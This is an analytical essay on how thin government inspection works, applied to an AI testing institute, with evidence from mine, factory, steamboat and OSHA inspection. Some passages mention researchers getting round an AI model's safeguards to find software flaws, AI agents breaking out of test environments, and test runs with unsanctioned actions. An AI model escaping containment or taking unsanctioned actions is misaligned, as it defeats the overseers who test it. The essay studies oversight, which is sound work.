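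The government has a fair reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. That reason is weaker for the testing rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

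CAISI also seems to have had little say when the government blocked two Anthropic models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The two sides explain the order differently:

- Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same flaws.
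- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the block, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

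The government acted against a developer, so this was not capture as Stigler described it. But outsiders could not tell whether the technical evidence supported the block or its removal. The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but an inspectorate that cannot publish its findings has to let the company it tested announce them.

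In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

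Working more closely with decision-makers could give CAISI more influence but also threaten its independence. CAISI was weak in June because the people making the decision could ignore it, so closer ties might help. Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have influence and stay open, because UK AISI's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI while the institute went on publishing. The risk is greater at CAISI, where staff have no protected right to put their findings on record before politicians decide what to do.

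### What each safeguard costs

A duty to publish probably gives a small inspectorate the most protection for the staff time it takes, because it works against pressure from both ministers and firms. If each of CAISI's roughly two evaluations a month took one person an extra week to prepare for publication, the work would take about half of one person's time. The law could set a deadline of, say, 60 days, allow a secret annex for dangerous details, and let a minister delay a report only by a written order that itself becomes public. Developers may share less if they expect publicity, so the duty should cover findings, not everything a company discloses. Publication also lets outsiders check the inspectors for bias, as anyone still can with the mines inspectors' reports.

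Rotation moves inspectors to another developer before they grow too close to the first. If an inspector needs four months to learn how a developer works, that learning takes up 17% of their time when they move every two years and 7% when they move every five. A small team may have nobody to swap with, because if only one person can judge biological risks, that person has to examine every developer. The team can still rotate who signs the final report. Two institutes could also take turns leading the tests of a developer, as American bank supervisors do, so that each would see where the other had been lenient.

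Inspecting in pairs makes a private deal harder, but it halves the number of sites that inspectors can visit. If 100 inspectors each visit a different site that is breaking a rule, and each notices the breach half the time, they find 50 breaches. In pairs they can visit only 50 sites and, if each notices things independently of the other, they find about 38. Even if one inspector in ten hides everything they see, inspectors working alone still report 45 breaches and pairs about 35. It makes more sense to send pairs to a random share of sites and wherever an official suspects a colleague. At an AI institute, a second reader can check a sample of the transcripts that the first reader dismissed, without knowing that they were dismissed.

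Cooling-off periods make officials wait some months before joining a firm they have overseen. If CAISI had 28 staff who stayed four years on average, seven would leave each year. Paying each of them for a six-month gap at $200,000 a year would cost $700,000, or 7% of its budget. Not paying them would be cheaper but would put off recruits, especially engineers who plan to serve for two years and then return to industry. American law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. The patent study suggests that this restriction starts too late, because examiners favoured possible employers as well as the ones that eventually hired them.

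Inspectors recruited from a developer may favor their old employer. The inspectorate can require them to sell their shares in the company and keep them off tests of its systems for a year or two, but it then loses the help of the people who know that company best. It would recover some of that knowledge by letting them advise on how the developer's systems work while someone else judges the test results.

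Protecting the inspectorate from ministers mainly takes legislation. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, authorize up to $20 million for it, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators see a conflict between testing for safety and the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth. Legal status alone would not have protected Burns. The law would also have to give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal, at the risk of keeping a bad director in office.

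Including workers or public groups in oversight brings in people who do not share the industry's outlook. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving such a group the same information as the regulator, a place in the regulator's negotiations with firms and the right to take a firm to court. British miners had a weak version of this from 1872, when the law let them inspect the mines they worked in, but their inspectors had no official status. The government also repeatedly rejected proposals to recruit sub-inspectors from among the miners.

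Workers do not always put safety first. At Llanerch colliery in Wales, the inspector had pressed for safety lamps, but the miners opposed them and the owners delayed. In 1890 a naked light ignited gas there and killed 176 people. An AI developer's employees may have a similar conflict, since many own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. An outside group would be freer to object, but its representative would need security clearance and enough technical knowledge to follow the tests. That representative would therefore come from the same small pool of experts. A body of 28 people could probably support only one or two cleared representatives, who would have the right to attach a dissent to any published report.

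## How to tell whether thin inspection works

Even an honest and independent inspectorate may make little difference to safety, and this is easy to miss in its own statistics. Counts of visits, orders and prosecutions measure how busy inspectors are. If prosecutions double, inspectors may have become better at finding breaches, or firms may be breaking the law more often.

Accident figures can mislead in both directions. Inspectors often find incomplete injury records and make the employer fill the gaps, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit that made the site safer. Levine (2012) told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

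Injuries can also fall after a visit that achieved nothing, because inspectors tend to come after a bad year and the next year is usually better anyway. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017), a draft of their 2019 article, gives figures for workplaces above the cutoff for OSHA's main inspection list. For every 100 full-time workers, these workplaces averaged 19.1 injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Four years later they averaged 9.5. Inspections can't account for the whole fall, because OSHA had made planned inspections at only 30% of these workplaces. Even if each inspection had cut injuries by a fifth, inspections would have lowered the average by only about 6%. The rest of the fall was probably a mixture of unusually bad years giving way to more typical ones and a general decline in injuries.

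A programme that selects its members by their results will look effective even if it has no effect. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs admit and keep only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average, so, as Levine points out, their members' good records are not evidence that the programmes work.

National accident rates avoid some of these problems, but they are not sensitive enough for judging an inspectorate with low coverage. Suppose that inspectors visit a different 1% of workplaces each year, and that each visit cuts injuries there by 9% for five years. At any time, 5% of workplaces are benefiting, so the national rate is lower by less than half a percent, which is too little to notice in the yearly figures. The national rate would fall noticeably only if the threat of a visit also reduced injuries at the other 95%.

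### Coal mines after 1850

Most historical evidence consists of national rates. A British coal miner's chance of dying in an accident at work halved between 1851 and 1872. Among underground workers it roughly halved again, from 2.75 deaths per 1,000 in 1871 to 1.34 in 1900. The number of deaths is a poor guide because the industry was growing, and if a workforce doubles while its death rate halves, the same number of people die.

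Parliament added inspectors and tightened the law during these years, but it is hard to say how much either contributed to the improvement. Mine owners did not have to report deaths to the Home Office until 1850, the year the inspectors started work, so there is no reliable earlier series to show whether the death rate was already falling. The inspectors also covered every coalfield from the beginning, leaving none uninspected for comparison.

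Mining technology improved over the same period. Fans gradually replaced the furnaces that drew air through the pits, and cages running in fixed guides replaced baskets swinging on ropes. Some owners would have bought this equipment anyway, because it let them dig deeper and raise more coal. Others may have bought it because an inspector pressed them to or told them how well it worked at another pit. In those cases, any improvement in safety was due to both the equipment and the inspection.

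Comparing causes of death doesn't show how much inspection reduced deaths. Inspectors concentrated on gas and shafts, so effective inspection should have reduced deaths from explosions and shaft accidents faster than deaths from roof falls, but better fans and winding gear would have produced the same pattern. A more useful test would be whether deaths fell sooner in districts where each inspector had fewer pits. Without that test, the mining record is compatible with either a large or a small effect of inspection.

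### Did the Factory Acts reduce child labour?

The case against the factory inspectors is that child labour was already declining before they started work. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered equipment. In 1835, 43% of workers in 982 mills were under eighteen. The 1788 survey defined children differently, but the fall is large. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, Nardinelli (1980) attributed the decline mainly to economic causes such as new machinery. Tuttle notes in a review of the debate that fines were also small compared with the value of children's work.

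However, the inspectors' own returns show a sudden drop in child labour just as enforcement began, after the factory census of 1835. Between 1835 and 1838, the number of children under thirteen in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9%.

Steam power can explain only part of this drop. Nardinelli estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14% of workers in steam-powered mills and 21% in water-powered ones. If every water mill had switched to steam, the overall share would have fallen by only about two percentage points, compared with an actual fall of eight. Nardinelli thought 14% was probably too high, and in Manchester the figure was 11%. But even at 11%, the share would have fallen by about five points, and only if the whole industry had converted in three years. If Marvel was right that the Act favoured steam mills over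 water mills, the law caused some of the switch.

A better reason to doubt the drop is that the 1838 figures depended on what mills reported. Owners had little reason to hide children before there was an effective law. Afterwards, if a surgeon certified an eleven-year-old as thirteen, the child was no longer counted among the younger children but still worked in the mill.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) checked the official picture against records from two groups of cotton mills, Quarry Bank in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. At the Strutt mills, the share of workers under thirteen was 17.9% in 1838, rose to 22% in 1841 and fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of these children was fairly stable from 1845 to 1860, and most of the later decline came after 1860.

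You and Tertzakian also looked up mill children in the 1851 census and found it had missed about a third of them. After correcting the cotton figures for this, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851, slightly more than the inspectors had counted in 1835. They conclude that the early Acts had limited effect. But the industry had grown, so a similar number of children could have been a smaller share of its workers. The census also counted textile workers outside factories. The two firms were also unusually large, and could more easily afford the schooling the law required.

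This whole debate relies on counts of children, but the Acts allowed most mills to employ children aged nine to twelve as long as they worked limited hours and went to school. A mill could comply by replacing one child who worked all day with two who each worked half a day, which doubled its number of children. This may partly explain why the share of children later rose again, from 4.6% in 1850 to 10.4% in 1869, according to the inspectors' returns in Tuttle's survey.

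Hours and schooling are therefore a fairer test. In 1851, Quarry Bank mill paid children a half-time wage of 1s 3d a week and kept a register of their school attendance. Owners could falsify registers, but these records suggest that the half-time system was operating there. The inspectors probably shortened children's working days more than they reduced the number of children at work. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, also questions how well Nardinelli's economic model fits decisions to send young children into such workplaces.

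### Steamboats under a weak law and a strong one

American steamboats offer a better test, because Congress tried two kinds of inspection on the same industry. An 1838 law had local federal judges appoint inspectors to examine boilers twice a year, but it gave the inspectors no criteria. Their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

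In 1852 the US Congress passed a law creating a federal inspection service, funded by the government. Every year its inspectors had to test each passenger steamboat's boilers by filling them with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The law barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compiles yearly rates of boiler explosions and deaths on the Mississippi and other western rivers. The table averages those rates over four periods.

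| Years | Law in force | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | None | 5.4 | 39 |
| 1831–38 | None until July 1838 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1839–52 | Weak law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–60 | Strong law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Steamboat travel was getting safer long before Congress acted, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of both laws. Langlois and colleagues allowed for the earlier trend and found no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions averaged about 63% below what the trend predicted. The gap was widest in 1856, at 80%, and had narrowed to 42% by 1860.

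Langlois and colleagues wanted to challenge the usual story that regulation rescued a failing industry, so their finding in favour of the 1852 law deserves some weight. But other things changed at about the same time. Better gauges and pumps that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was docked had become common shortly before 1852. In 1849 the government had printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. When the researchers analysed the data as if the law had started in 1848 or 1850, they found no clear effect, which suggests these changes were not enough to explain the drop. With only eight years of data after the law, they could not separate the effects of the pressure tests from those of the licensing or the new equipment.

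The data are also rough, because the counts come from newspapers, government reports and directories of lost ships, and the distances travelled are estimates. Popular accounts are less reliable still. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. The series for the western rivers implies about 16 explosions and 240 deaths in all of 1852. The entry covers the entire country, but that may not explain the whole difference.

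Early results can mislead even when they are accurate. In a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a man who had campaigned for the Act reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The series implies about ten deaths from explosions there in 1853, but more than 110 in 1854.

The steamboats are not strictly an example of thin inspection, since both laws required inspectors to examine every boiler. The weak law required more frequent inspections than the strong law of 1852, which required a yearly pressure test. Inspections under the 1852 law were better because inspectors had a definite test to perform, did not depend on owners for their income and could keep an unsafe boat from carrying passengers.

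### What modern trials have found

The best evidence on thin inspection comes from studies of individual workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen. They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims rather than employers' injury logs, because an inspection gives an employer no new reason to record claims differently.

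Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a plausible range of 8% to 51%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The study found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs. Employment grew slightly more at the inspected firms, and a loss of more than about 0.5% is unlikely. The effect on sales is much less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

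Levine told Congress that this was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample. They had to find comparison firms themselves, matching by industry, region and size. Some of these may have been firms that the agency had picked but its inspectors had decided not to visit. The department's rating seems fairer, although the department also notes that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

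The later study of OSHA's lottery had a proper control group and was much larger, with 13,251 workplaces according to Arnold Ventures. It also found no significant effect on business. Li and Singleton (2019) used a different feature of the same programme, the injury-rate cutoff that put a workplace on the main inspection list.

| Study | What it compared | Fall in injuries at inspected workplaces | Period |
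|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Firms inspected at random and matched firms | 9.4% | At least five years |
| Johnson and colleagues | Winners and losers of OSHA's lottery | 9%, or 3–4% on a more cautious estimate | Five years, or four for the cautious estimate |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cutoff | About 20% for one measure, no clear effect on others | First year after the inspection cycle |

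Since workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, the effect of an inspection is

fall in the injury rate at the cutoff ÷ rise in the chance of an inspection

The chance of a planned inspection rose by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff. According to the draft, an inspection prevented 1.8 injuries per 100 workers. This implies that workplaces just above the cutoff had only about 0.4 fewer injuries per 100 workers than those just below. The estimate is that difference divided by 0.227, so any error in the difference is more than four times as large in the estimate.

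Li and Singleton may have found a larger effect than the other studies partly because of this imprecision. Their result also applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, which had very high injury rates and so more hazards to remove. They could not match every workplace to its inspection record, and correcting for that could lower their estimate to about 17%.

The fall appeared in the combined count of injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Total recorded injuries did not clearly fall, nor did injuries that led to time off when counted separately. Li and Singleton suggest that some injuries became less severe and needed only medical treatment. The figures came from employers, who may instead have recorded similar injuries in a milder category. When inspectors returned, they cited few workplaces for poor records, which is some evidence against that explanation.

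They found no effect five or six years after the original injury survey, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. OSHA also sent letters to employers with high injury rates. Li and Singleton found no measurable improvement among employers just above the cutoff for a letter, so the letters were evidently no substitute for inspections.

Levine lists eight older studies, none of them randomised. Five found fewer injuries after at least some kinds of OSHA inspection, and three found no effect. The newer studies make it likely that a visit to a dangerous workplace prevents some of its injuries, probably closer to 5% or 10% than 20%. They provide little evidence about workplaces that inspectors never visit, where the research on fines and press releases found the larger benefits.

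### How many inspectors are enough?

If one inspection prevents injuries, more inspectors should prevent more of them, but nobody has established how many a country needs. The usual benchmarks come from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) recommends one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrialising ones, 20,000 in transition economies and 40,000 in less developed countries.

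The paper does not base these numbers on evidence about injuries. It calls them "reasonable benchmarks", says that there is no official definition of a sufficient number, and explains that inspectors per worker was the only measure that countries could compare. The benchmarks seem to reflect what governments can afford, since a rich country with 30 million workers needs 3,000 inspectors and a poor one with as many workers needs 750, even if work in the poor country is more dangerous.

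Ratios of inspectors to workers would be useless for AI. A ratio of one inspector per 10,000 workers would require only half an inspector for a developer with 5,000 employees. The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) argues that effective inspection depends on more than inspectors' powers and resources, and treats enforcement as part of a wider system that includes law-making and cooperation with employers and workers.

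Researchers have varied the number of inspections more often than the number of staff. The Gujarat experiment comes closest to a trial of extra staff. Its results were weak, but the new teams visited plants at random and the regulator rarely punished small breaches, so the experiment does not show that extra inspectors are always wasted.

A government that is hiring inspectors anyway could run a better test at little cost. OSHA had 81 area offices during its targeting programme. If it had money for 40 new inspectors, it could place one in each of 40 offices chosen at random and add inspectors to the others a few years later. An office's total injuries would hardly change, so researchers should compare the workplaces that the new inspectors could visit with similar ones elsewhere. Suppose each new inspector makes 40 visits a year and each visit prevents 0.8 serious injuries over four years.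 One year's visits would then prevent 32 injuries over four years, an average of eight a year. If the office's area has 2,500 serious injuries a year, chance alone will often move the total by 50. Even so, at the $53,500 per injury that Johnson and colleagues estimated, preventing those 32 injuries is worth $1.7 million, while the visits cost about $136,000.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

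These methods work for injuries because injuries are common. An inspectorate that exists to prevent rare disasters cannot judge itself by counting them. If disasters happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of having none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

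After ten years without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. An inspectorate would need 300 years without a disaster to show that the rate was below one a century.

A clean record is also weak evidence that inspection helped. Suppose inspection halves the rate of disasters from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from 37% to 61%, so such a decade is quite likely with or without inspection. For the same reason, a single disaster is weak evidence that inspection failed.

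The formula is even less useful for AI because it assumes that the rate stays constant. Ten years without an incident involving older models would not put an upper limit on the risk from a new, more capable one.

Counting near misses gives more data than counting disasters. If AI agents break out of test environments 40 times one year and 20 times the next, luck is unlikely to explain the fall. A fall from 20 to 10 could be luck. But the number of known break-outs also depends on how hard developers look and what they choose to report. Nobody yet knows how many break-outs there are for each disaster, or whether the same safeguards prevent both.

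### What an AI inspectorate can measure

An AI inspectorate can measure whether its work finds faults and gets them fixed. Each measure below can mislead officials who rely on it alone.

| Measure | How it can mislead | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before release | Falls if models improve, but also if testers get worse | Plant known faults and count how many the testers find |
| Share of faults fixed | Developers may fix the easy ones first | Report serious faults separately and retest them |
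| Faults found only after release | Depends on how hard outsiders look | Use the same period after every release |
| Back-check results | Two teams may share a blind spot | Give the second team different tests |

Planting faults helps interpret the first measure. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they are catching about 75%. If they also find 30 real faults, the true total is probably around 40, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. With only 20 planted faults, the detection rate could plausibly be as low as 50% or as high as 90%.

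The third measure comes closest to an outcome the public cares about. If testers find 24 serious faults before release and outsiders find six more in the next six months, the tests caught 80% of the faults known by then. If that share drops over several releases, the tests are probably falling behind the models.

An inspectorate that chooses smaller updates for examination by lottery can compare them with the unexamined ones, following the logic of the Californian study. Suppose it examines 18 of 36 updates a year, and serious faults come to light after release in 40% of the unexamined updates and 20% of the examined ones. In the first year, that would be about seven updates against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five years, it would be 36 out of 90 against 18 out of 90, which would be strong evidence that the examinations work. The inspectorate would have to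 keep the same lottery and definition of a serious fault throughout, but it could update the tests.

So far the AI bodies have mostly published measures of activity, such as how many evaluations they have run. The dozens of vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI's pre-deployment tests are closer to a result, but that figure does not measure how many others the tests missed or how many of the vulnerabilities found were later fixed by developers. The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to judge.

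UK AISI's report on its July incident sets the best example so far. It gave the total number of runs as well as the number with unsanctioned actions, so readers could work out a rate for each model. If the institute published similar figures for ordinary tests, and reported what happened to each serious fault after the developer heard about it, outsiders could start to judge whether its work makes models safer.
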